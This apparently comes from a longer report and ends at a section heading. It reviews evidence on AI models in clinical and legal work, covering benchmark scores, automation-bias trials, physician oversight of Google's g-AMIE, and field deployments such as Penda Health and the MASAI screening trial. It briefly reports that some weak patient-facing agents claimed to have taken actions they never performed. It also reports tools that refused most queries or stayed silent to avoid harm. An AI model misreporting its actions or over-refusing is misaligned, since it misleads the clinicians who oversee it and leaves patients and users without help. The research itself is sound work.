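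In one study, 101 US generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. An AI grader scored the physicians and the models against the same ratings. The grader agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another. The score combined the share of recommended actions that were appropriate with the share of appropriate actions that the plan covered. A severe error counted 24 times as much as a mild one.

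Access to AI raised the doctors' scores, but the assisted doctors still scored below the leading models working alone. When they used GPT-5.4, they sent it fewer than two messages per case on average and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added all its recommendations to their own, their scores would have risen above GPT-5.4's, so the doctors evidently knew things that the model had missed.

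This comparison comes close to testing the claim about autonomy, and the professional's involvement seems to have lowered the score. But the gap probably overstates the models' advantage. The grader often counted an action as omitted if the plan implied it without stating it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor may provide without writing them in the plan.

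Every model also performed worse when cases were altered in ways that should not affect the advice. Specialists chose ten of these changes for each case, such as adding an item of medical history. A second model can catch some errors, but only if it is strong. Models improved more when reviewing another model's answer than their own, by 2.6 percentage points overall.

A model can avoid harmful acts by saying very little. *IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered study, scored harmful acts (commission) separately from harmful failures to help (omission) and found that the two scores rank models differently. Commission scores ranged from 0.09 for GPT-5.2 to 0.61 for Mistral's model (higher means more harm). One explanation is that developers penalise harmful statements in training but ignore unhelpful silence. However, the researchers could not observe the training, and the results did not support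 their prediction that more intense safety training would go with a larger gap between the information a model has and the information it provides.

### Reading a health record and changing it

An AI agent connected to a health record can place an order itself, whereas advice causes harm only if someone acts on it. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) was among the first tests of such agents. Two physicians wrote 300 tasks for a simulated record system that held the de-identified data of 100 real patients. Half the tasks required finding information, such as a patient's latest magnesium level, and half required an action, such as recording a blood pressure or ordering a drug. The table gives the success rates of three of the twelve models tested.

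| Model | Information tasks | Action tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 85.3% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o | 72.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52.7% | 71.3% |

Nine of the twelve models did worse on actions than on lookups. Gemini 1.5 Pro was one of three exceptions, so a buyer cannot infer one score from the other. The two halves of the test also overlap, because many actions depend on a lookup. One task was to check a patient's potassium and, if it was low, use a formula to order a replacement dose. An agent that misread the result would order the wrong dose even if it applied the formula correctly. The test checked the contents of each order but did not carry it out.

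These models are long out of date. Warner and colleagues describe a second version of the test that adds calculation tools and a memory that stores an instruction after each failure. A clinic could similarly store instructions based on the errors its reviewers catch, but these would change the system, so it would need retesting.

Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on longer tasks in *PhysicianBench*. They adapted 100 tasks from real consultations in 21 specialties, and other physicians reviewed each one. A typical task takes 27 calls to the record system. The agent finds the relevant results, decides what to do, places the orders and writes the note. The simulated system carries out the orders, and the graders check the record afterwards. Each task has about seven checkpoints, and the agent must pass all of them to complete it.

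GPT-5.5 ranked first of twelve models, completing 46% of the tasks on a single attempt, and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second with 32%. Averaged across the models, clinical reasoning accounted for 50% of the failed checkpoints, placing orders for 19%, documentation for 18% and retrieval for 12%. These are shares of the failures, so they do not measure how often an agent fails at retrieval, for example.

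The two best models seldom reached a plainly wrong conclusion. More often they left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. When they failed to place an order, they had usually described the right action in the note but never entered it in the system. A colleague who reads that note may assume the patient is already getting the drug.

Omissions like this weaken the case for relying on approval before action. A doctor who must approve each order may well stop a wrong dose, but she has nothing to review when an order is missing. If most errors are omissions, as in both these studies, the clinic also needs to start from the patient's problems and check what each one requires.

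Results for the most dangerous cases can differ greatly from the average. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) tested 16 models with simulated patients and counted holding back for safety as a valid outcome. Leading models with high diagnostic accuracy broke safety constraints in over half of the high-risk cases. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that talk to patients, the leading agents passed the clinical safety assessment in 97–99% of conversations.

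The two tests apply different rules, but one agent could produce both figures. If 2% of conversations are high-risk and the agent fails half of those but no others, it still passes 99% overall. A clinic should ask a vendor how many high-risk cases the test included and what share of them the agent failed.

The choice of model also mattered. The weakest agent in *PatientAgentBench* failed on safety in about one conversation in six. The most common shortcoming was again an omission, in which agents recognised that a patient was suicidal but did not give the number of a crisis line. Some weak agents also claimed to have taken actions when they had called no tool. Agents built on the leading Claude and GPT models rarely did this.

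### Average success and reliability

An agent with a 46% success rate might always complete the same 46 tasks out of 100, or it might have a 46% chance of completing each of the 100. The first kind of agent would be much more useful, because a clinic could give it only the tasks it can do.

In PhysicianBench, every model attempted every task three times, which separates the tasks a model completes reliably from those where its result varies between runs. GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once on 57% of the tasks and all three times on 28%. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have succeeded all three times on only about 10%. Some tasks were therefore well within its ability, but on nearly three in ten it succeeded only once or twice, with the same patient and instructions each time.

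When GPT-5.5 passed a task on one attempt, it also passed on both other attempts only about 60% of the time, so one successful demonstration is weak evidence of reliability. Running each case several times and escalating those with conflicting answers would help, but would not catch mistakes the model makes every time.

Average scores also don't show how task length affects success. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

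Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours, meaning its odds of success on two-hour tasks are one to one, and those odds halve whenever the task length doubles. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is a quarter as long, or 30 minutes. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to one, which this model reaches only on tasks of about 73 seconds. Saying that the model "can do two-hour tasks" would accurately describe its 50% horizon, but it would be dangerous for a hospital to rely on that description when deciding what the model may do unchecked.

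The numbers in this example are invented, and a real curve may be steeper or shallower. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so its time horizons do not transfer directly to a clinic or a law firm. A clinic or firm could collect the same kind of data by recording how long each task takes a professional and reporting the agent's success rate separately for short and long tasks.

### Commercial legal research tools

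Companies sold AI legal research tools well before any outsider had tested them properly. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) ran the first preregistered evaluation of these tools in *Hallucination-Free?*. They put their questions and plan on record beforehand, gave more than 200 legal queries to LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products and, for comparison, GPT-4, and then reviewed the answers by hand.

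"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" defines a hallucination as a response that contains incorrect information or falsely asserts that a source supports a proposition. By this definition, the three commercial tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65% of queries accurately. Westlaw AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated almost twice as often as the other two. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers, such as refusals, to more than 60% of queries, which partly explains its lower hallucination rate.

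All three tools retrieve documents before they answer. A Thomson Reuters executive had claimed that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero", and LexisNexis had promised answers grounded in authoritative content. Other marketing described citations as "hallucination-free". A vendor could defend that description by counting only citations of nonexistent cases as hallucinations. In one answer, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. *Casey* is a real case and a link to it would work, but a lawyer who relied on the answer would get the law wrong.

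A better objection to the headline figures is that the researchers chose many of their queries to expose weaknesses, so 17% is not the chance that an ordinary search goes wrong. One query contained a false premise about how Justice Ginsburg had voted on same-sex marriage, and the software failed to correct it. Lawyers do hold mistaken beliefs, but a firm would have to look at its own queries to learn how often they appear.

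Magesh and colleagues give several reasons why retrieval is harder in law than in other fields. Search software usually looks for similar wording, but a judgment with the right words may come from another state or an earlier period. An exception may apply instead of the general rule, and a model trained on far more examples of the general rule may follow it even when the retrieved document states the exception.

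The tools have changed since then, so the rates describe earlier versions. The definition is still useful because a firm that checks only whether each cited case exists would miss the *Casey* error.

### Agents that do legal research

Earlier legal tests mostly asked a model for one answer without outside documents, so they did not explore hallucination in multi-step work, as *LexAgentHallu* (2026) points out. In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as agents that could search the web and a database of court opinions, read what they found and go back to it to look things up. Practising US attorneys wrote the 413 questions.

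In the published sample question, a Virginia trucking company leases two refrigerated trailers. Both break down, and the manufacturer goes bankrupt. The lease requires the company to keep paying whatever happens. The agent has to say whether the company may stop paying and whether the leasing firm is responsible for the defects.

For each question, the attorneys wrote a checklist of the points a correct answer must contain, nine on average. An answer counts as fully correct only if it contains every point and its cited sources check out. GPT-5.4 graded the answers and matched the majority view of three attorneys on 87% of checklist items, compared with 83% agreement between the attorneys.

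The researchers also asked each model for a single answer without tools, which gives the most direct comparison yet of one-step and multi-step legal work by the same model. Partial credit is the share of checklist items that an answer met, weighted by importance.

| Model | Fully correct, single answer | Fully correct, as agent | Partial credit, single answer | Partial credit, as agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
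| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.7% | 42.9% | 63.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.8% | 40.0% | 57.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 20.8% | 60.8% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.2% | 12.6% | 42.6% | 68.0% |

Every model did far better as an agent, and the weakest agent beat the strongest model working without tools. The comparison changes both the number of steps and access to documents, and access probably matters more. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that agents are the riskier choice for legal work, since a lawyer who pastes the question into a plain chatbot instead of using an agent gets a much worse answer. These agents could read but could not file or send anything, so the test supports letting software search but provides no evidence about letting it act.

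Models that took more steps did not generally give better answers. Claude Opus 4.8 took about 12 turns per question, the fewest of any model, while Kimi K2.6 took almost 100 and was fully correct on 15.5% of questions. On the trailer question, Kimi made 174 tool calls and met every point on the checklist, but failed because it cited no authority. These comparisons are between different models, so they do not show how searching more or less would affect one model's answers.

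Part of the gap between 85% partial credit and 43% fully correct comes from requiring an answer to meet every point. If an answer had an 85% chance of meeting each of nine points independently, it would meet all nine only 23% of the time. Opus did better because its errors cluster in the same answers. All-or-nothing scores depend heavily on the length of the checklist. Across all the models, they fell from 42% on questions with six points or fewer to 15% on those with thirteen or more.

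Across the models, 29.5% of answers missed at least one of the points the attorneys had weighted most heavily, such as the central legal conclusion. Another 4.3% met the whole checklist but had a bad link or a source that did not match the claim. The models did best on health law, where 44% of answers were fully correct, and worst on family law, where 15% were. Every model did worse on questions that required it to reconcile several or conflicting authorities.

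Success rates were lower still when the agent had to produce a finished document. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, published its own test in May 2026. *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes tasks that give the agent an instruction and a client's files and ask for work that a lawyer could review. The agent passes a task only if its work meets every item on the task's checklist. In *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (2026), Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra report that Claude Opus 4.7 passed 7.1% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 2.1%. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, ran the test independently. Claude Fable 5 scored highest at 14.2%, and the next models scored 7.5%.

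Agents that checked a draft and then revised it passed more often, by 1.5 percentage points on average, and those that never went back to the draft passed less often. Good agents may be more likely to revise, so revising may not have caused the difference.

A 7% pass rate means that a lawyer had something to add or correct in nearly all the drafts. The failed drafts were not necessarily dangerous, since one missing item fails the whole document. A firm also cannot track progress by comparing published scores. Vals AI, which produces *Legal Research Bench*, also runs Harvey's test and warns that its results are not comparable with those of Artificial Analysis, which has since changed its scoring.

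### From test scores to practice

Test cases usually contain the facts that the model needs. Wu's reviewers added missing details to unclear cases, and the trailer question gives the lease terms and sequence of events. In practice, a patient on apixaban may not mention her stomach ulcer, and a client may not mention the letter that ruins his case. *GPAgentBench-2K* has models interact with a simulated patient, but the patient is another piece of software. Real error rates could be higher than in tests when the outcome depends on a fact that nobody volunteers.

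The tests may understate how well AI handles routine work, because their cases are hard. Primary care doctors send specialists the problems that puzzle them, and the legal questions took about four attorney-hours each to write and review. An agent that completes 46% of PhysicianBench might do much better on easier tasks such as routine renewals and simple contract queries. However, Drozdov and colleagues included only questions with an objectively correct answer, which leaves out strategy, negotiation and advice to a worried client.

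Published questions can also leak into a model's training data, and a model trained on the answers will look safer than it is. To see how this would affect scores, Wu and colleagues gave two models the 30% of cases they had made public. Both models scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones. None of the models in the main study showed this pattern. Drozdov and colleagues keep all but five of their questions private. MedAgentBench and PhysicianBench are fully public, so a future model's high score on either will be harder to trust.

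Most of these tests also have no human score for comparison. No doctors attempted the PhysicianBench tasks under the same conditions, and no lawyers took the legal research test, so nobody knows whether a junior associate would score higher than 43% in the same time. A lawyer working alone would surely not score 100%, since experienced attorneys who graded the same answers disagreed on about one checklist item in six.

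Finally, tests count an error that a professional would catch at once the same as one that would reach the client. A lawyer finds a dead link in seconds, but she may have to repeat the research to notice that the controlling case is missing. Suppose this takes her two hours at $300 an hour and catches 70% of the answers that lack a crucial point. If 29.5% of answers lack one, which is the average rate, her review is worth its cost whenever the missing point would cost the client more than about $2,900. Most lawsuits involve more than that.

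## Experiments on human review and other safeguards

The 70% catch rate in that calculation is invented, as are the catch rates for the clinic's doctors. Researchers can measure a real catch rate by planting errors in AI advice and counting how often professionals accept them. Most of these trials involve doctors, while the comparable evidence on legal work comes largely from students.

### Accepting wrong advice

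*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

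| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong and almost none when it was right. Even the most experienced radiologists, who could see the images themselves, misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Users would probably stop trusting a real product that was wrong 30% of the time, so these figures are not estimates of how radiologists would perform in daily practice.

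Advice from a language model also comes with reasons, written in confident prose. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, planned a trial to see whether physicians would notice when such advice was wrong. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half were offered the unaltered recommendations, and the other half were offered a set in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six.

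*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the group given unaltered advice and 73.3% in the group given flawed advice, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an adjusted gap of 18.3 points.

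These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was twice the average. The physicians would then have reached the right diagnosis in about 54% of those cases based on the adjusted gap, or 62% based on the raw gap. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of the right answers probably came from physicians who never saw the error.

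Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the trial shows that a serious problem remained after training, but not how much the training helped. It also had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than with none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did measure accuracy without AI. It reports that wrong AI advice pushed accuracy well below that baseline, while correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, since no probability above 10% can rise tenfold. Multiplying the odds by ten would raise a 50% chance of an accurate decision to about 91%.

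A trial with real patients had more reassuring results. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had help from a chatbot called PreA with those of physicians who did not. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They took this as evidence that physicians were not simply adopting the chatbot's text. But the notes would also look alike if physicians ignored the chatbot, or if it usually suggested what they would have done anyway. The comparison does not show how physicians respond to a wrong suggestion.

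### Help from advice that is usually right

Doctors in daily practice would get mostly sound advice from a model, but the best-known early trial found no significant benefit from access to one. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Some physicians could use GPT-4 and conventional resources, while the others had conventional resources alone. As reported in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, and physicians took 519 seconds per case with the model and 565 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The model by itself scored 16 points higher than the physicians who did not have it.

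Later trials have made the finding that access to AI does not help doctors out of date. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a second GPT-4 trial, in which physicians received patient information in stages and improved modestly with the model. It also cites signs of larger benefits when physicians receive AI training or the software is part of a collaborative workflow. In the trial by Wu and colleagues, access to GPT-5.4 raised doctors' scores, though the leading models still did better alone.

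The Pakistani trial suggests how such a gap can arise. Its physicians missed the diagnosis in 9.5% of cases even with unaltered advice, and reached it in very roughly 58% of cases with wrong advice. Suppose an AI system is wrong in a share p of cases. Alone, it is right in 1 − p of them. With these physicians making the final decision, the share of right diagnoses is

0.905 × (1 − p) + 0.58 × p.

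The physicians would improve on the system's own accuracy, 1 − p, only if p were above about 14%. If the system were wrong in 30% of cases, they would raise accuracy from 70% to about 81%. If it were wrong in 5%, they would lower accuracy from 95% to about 89%, because they would overrule or overlook far more good advice than bad.

This calculation casts serious doubt on the claim that a professional's approval always makes an AI system safer, but it does not show that clinics should stop requiring it. It counts every error equally, so a doctor who corrects no minor errors but stops a fatal dose would seem to add almost nothing. The physicians in the trial were also making their own diagnoses, with optional advice. A doctor whose only task is to veto dangerous orders might overrule good advice less often.

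### Approval after the consultation

Google tested an arrangement closer to a veto. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapted AMIE, the company's diagnostic chatbot, to interview patients without giving individual diagnoses or treatment advice. They called this version g-AMIE, for "guardrailed". One agent takes the history, lists possible diagnoses and asks further questions to narrow them down. Another checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain advice, making up to three attempts. After the conversation, a third agent writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps.

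A primary care physician then reads the note beside a transcript of the conversation. She can edit the note and the message, and she either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient receives nothing specific to their case until she approves it, but she can do this hours later, so the conversation can go ahead without her.

Two groups of clinicians did the same job as g-AMIE, under the same rule against giving advice. One group had 20 early-career primary care physicians, and the other had 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios, and g-AMIE and both groups each handled every scenario once. The supervising physicians did not know who had conducted each interview.

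| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Supervisor's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

The supervisors' edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse in 21.7% of scenarios, about three times as often as they improved them. Independent physicians judged that the supervisors failed to edit g-AMIE's patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. The arrangement produced better results with g-AMIE than with either group of clinicians because g-AMIE's drafts were better, not because the supervisors improved them.

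Vedadi and colleagues offer several reasons for caution. Edits to a very good draft are more likely to make it worse than better, while edits to a poor draft are more likely to improve it, so some of the pattern may be regression towards the mean. The supervisors had no training in the task and may have disagreed with the graders about what a good note contains. But they consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up or misremembered. Such details can matter. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Supervisors also often added urgent referrals and warnings, which the grading captured poorly. Their edits tended to improve follow-up plans but worsen the choice of tests.

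The comparison with clinicians is weaker than it looks in the table. Physicians normally tell patients what they think during a consultation, but these physicians had to avoid doing so, in typed conversations and without any practice. The actors followed scripts with a known answer, so they had no embarrassing symptoms to conceal and no reason to stop replying. Nobody's health depended on the advice, so the study measured the quality of the paperwork rather than harm to patients. All the researchers worked for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

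Supervising g-AMIE took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. If that comparison holds across the two studies, a clinic could see more patients with the same doctors, but it would have to weigh that gain against the uncertain benefit of the physicians' edits.

### Reasoning and sources in legal work

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), the best trial of legal work, compared OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length, with Vincent AI, a legal research tool from vLex that retrieves legal documents. In the trial, 127 law students each completed six assignments, two with each tool and two without AI (Needham, 2025, *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*). The assignments included an email to a client, a legal memo and a contract.

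LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) reports the working paper's gains for each tool. The count of hallucinations without AI comes from vLex's press release *Ready for Primetime* (2025), which quotes the study.

| | Gain in quality, on four of six assignments | Time saved, on five of six | Hallucinations in all submitted work |
|---|---|---|---|
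| o1-preview | 10–28% | 12–28% | 11 |
| Vincent AI | 8–15% | 14–37% | 3 |
| No AI | (baseline) | (baseline) | 4 |

Neither tool improved the contract, a non-disclosure agreement. The reasoning model, o1-preview, deepened the legal analysis in three assignments. Evidence on whether either tool made the work more accurate was mixed, except that o1-preview improved accuracy when students had to analyse a single document supplied with the assignment. This fits the earlier tests in which reasoning helped a model combine facts it already had.

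The difference in hallucinations is large in relative terms but based on small counts. Each condition covered about 254 assignments, so 11 hallucinations is roughly four per hundred assignments. If the two tools were equally likely to hallucinate, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur about 6% of the time. vLex's claim that its tool hallucinates "even less than humans" is based on a difference of one hallucination.

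Students using o1-preview could have checked every authority before submitting, so these eleven hallucinations got past a human reviewer. Students may check less carefully than a lawyer whose name is on the brief, though they also had less reason to hurry than a busy associate.

The trial supports part of the popular view, since the model with stronger reasoning left more false statements. But the two products also differ in their underlying models, and Vincent supplies ready-made prompts, so the extra errors may have come from the lack of retrieved sources rather than from the reasoning. A firm can combine stronger reasoning with retrieved sources, as the legal agents that Drozdov and colleagues tested do.

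### Checking the citations

A firm can also use software to look for errors that its lawyers miss. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, took 1,000 excerpts from US appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planted citation errors in half of them. They added 300 statements in which language models described what a particular case had decided, most of them incorrectly. In total, 1,107 of the 4,499 citations contained an error.

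They then gave five models search tools and a procedure for checking each citation in turn. GPT-5 did best and caught 84.4% of the errors. It reliably detected cases that did not exist and case names that did not match the reference. Its record on subtler errors was uneven:

- It caught 95.2% of misquotations, which the researchers had made by replacing a word or two with synonyms.
- It caught 83.2% of the citations in which a real case did not support the proposition.
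- It caught 52.8% of wrong page references.

A simple database lookup would catch only the invented cases and mismatched names. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described an error that such a lookup would miss. A commercial legal tool, asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence, might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a real case as accepting the defence under certain conditions, although the case does not say this. Even GPT-5 with search tools missed about one in six errors of this type.

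Some of the failures occurred because page numbers and many judgments are available only in commercial databases. A person without a lawyer would therefore get a weaker check from the same model than a large firm would.

Another option is for the software to withhold the brief until the lawyer has opened each source. The support for this comes mainly from accounts like the public defender's, in which reading the case revealed the error. The experiments with doctors suggest that having the source in view is not enough. The radiologists had the mammogram and the supervising physicians had the transcript, yet many still accepted poor suggestions or made poor edits. A firm that adopts the rule would do better to have the lawyer mark the passage that supports the proposition, which is harder to do without reading the source.

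### Second opinions and confidence displays

A second model can also help a human reviewer decide where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, similar in design to the one in Pakistan. All the physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, and three of those recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw two warnings. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, as a rough guide to how much to trust it in general. The second was a score and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three models from different families.

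The physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit is probably real but might be small, and the trial cannot show which of the two warnings produced it. The trial is also not a replication of the 2025 result, because no group saw advice without the planted errors.

Planted errors may also make the traffic light look better than it is. The researchers altered ChatGPT's advice, so a model that judged the case afresh had a good chance of noticing. Natural errors are harder to catch if the models learned the same outdated rule or share a gap in knowledge, because all three may then rate a wrong answer highly and give the physician a green light.

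*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found that leading models did well on established Indian contract principles and older cases but poorly on recent changes to statutes, such as the 2018 amendments to the Specific Relief Act. Their high-confidence error rate peaked at 31.7%. A display based on the model's own confidence would not help a lawyer catch these errors, and the lawyer would need the date of the latest amendment instead.

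### What reviewers need

The trials differ in how much the reviewer could know independently of the AI, and this seems to matter considerably. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred to an AI system more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. Among physicians, deference was particularly strong when they saw a language model's explanation first. A clinic could therefore require the doctor to record a diagnosis before seeing the software's. This is the most labour-intensive form of review because the doctor has to work through the whole case, and it cannot catch a mistake that she would have made herself.

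Human review also fails when the AI and the reviewer lack the same fact. The physicians who supervised g-AMIE could read the whole conversation, but it contained only the answers to questions g-AMIE had asked. The scenarios listed "red flag" symptoms worth asking about, and g-AMIE covered 64% of them, compared with 40% and 52% for the two groups of clinicians. Not all of these questions were essential, but a supervisor cannot find an unmentioned symptom by reading the transcript. A laboratory result or a call to the patient might reveal it.

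Reviewers also need enough time, although the evidence for this is less direct. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a trial in which about 100 law students wrote memos on an unfamiliar area of law. Students who had used AI to summarise the sources did 50–70% better on that task and also did better on the next one, which everyone had to do without AI. When everyone revised a memo with AI at the end, weak memos often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse.

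The students had only 20 minutes for this revision, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, and the researchers advise lawyers not to use AI under tight deadlines or when tired. The trial did not compare short and long revisions, so haste may not have been the cause. In Google's study, the supervisors' edits similarly helped the weaker drafts more often and tended to harm g-AMIE's. The pattern appeared both when physicians revised and when students revised with an AI model, so regression towards the mean is a plausible explanation for both results.

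The case that time matters is stronger when checking is hard. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. Longer output also takes more work to check. g-AMIE's notes were considerably longer than the clinicians' and took slightly longer to review, and supervisors spent some of their effort shortening them. A clinic can reduce its doctors' review work by limiting a draft to the facts that bear on the decision.

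Authority to refuse is the condition with the least experimental support, since none of these trials varied it. Google's supervisors could always decline to send a message, but their only alternative was to request a follow-up consultation. In interviews, they said they wanted more flexible ways to contact the patient and arrange urgent care. Vedadi and colleagues think the supervisors might have made different decisions with those options. A doctor who is missing one fact should be able to ask for it without approving the plan or making the patient wait for another consultation. A lawyer needs the same freedom to delay a filing, though a partner facing a deadline may object.

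GPT-5's citation checker caught 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score of 55.0% implies that only about 41% of its alerts were correct. If these scores count individual citations, it also flagged about 40% of the citations that had no errors.

In the test, one citation in four contained an error. Real drafts should contain fewer. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to write legal documents, 6.6% of its citations were invented or had the wrong case name. If a brief has twenty citations and one is false, then at the rates above the checker would probably catch it but would also raise about eight false alarms. A lawyer who has looked up eight sound citations may well stop trusting the checker and dismiss the ninth alert.

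Encountering a real error may make people more careful. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* surveyed 380 law students, and those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. Careful students may just notice more fabrications, but planting errors, as the clinic did in its audit, might keep reviewers alert as well as measure how many they catch. To limit false alarms, a firm could have the checker block a filing only for invented cases and mismatched names, which it detects reliably. A lawyer would still read every case the argument depends on, flagged or not.

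## Healthcare systems allowed to act within limits

Some health services already let AI influence or decide the care of real patients. The software ranges from tools that can only warn a clinician to tools allowed to send a prescription before any doctor has read the case.

### Warnings during a visit

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. In 2025 it worked with OpenAI to test AI Consult, a tool built on the language model GPT-4o, across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. The tool checked the clinician's notes as she entered them. It showed a green light if it found no problem, yellow for a concern she could choose to read, and red for one she had to read before continuing. She could still disregard a red warning, and the tool could not order a test or a drug.

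*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compares clinicians who worked with the tool to clinicians who worked without it. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study found no significant difference in the share of patients who later said they were not feeling better.

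Warnings like these can catch omissions, which approval before action tends to miss. The patient is still in the room, so the clinician can ask the question she forgot. But the warning helps only if she acts on it. Early in the study, more than a third of visits with the tool ended with a red warning unresolved. That share fell to about a fifth after Penda coached its staff.

OpenAI supplied the model and helped run the study. The raters judged written records, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make care look better than it was. Still, the study is evidence from ordinary clinics that a language model with no authority to act can reduce errors.

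### One radiologist or two

Sweden's breast-screening programme normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and they decided whether to call the woman back for more tests. The software therefore determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, but at least one always did.

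The trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading. The AI arrangement found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0, and required 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers is not enough to show a benefit, because some would never have caused illness. A better test is the number of interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one is due.

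Gommers and colleagues reported the final results in The Lancet in January 2026. The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per thousand women screened with AI and 1.76 per thousand screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial met its goal of showing that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, but it did not establish that AI lowers the rate, because the confidence interval includes 1. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without AI. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct negative result.

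These results are the strongest field evidence for matching review to estimated risk. They come from one product in one country, and the trial did not measure deaths. Nobody tested removing the remaining radiologist from low-risk scans, so the results do not justify doing that.

### A diagnosis without a doctor

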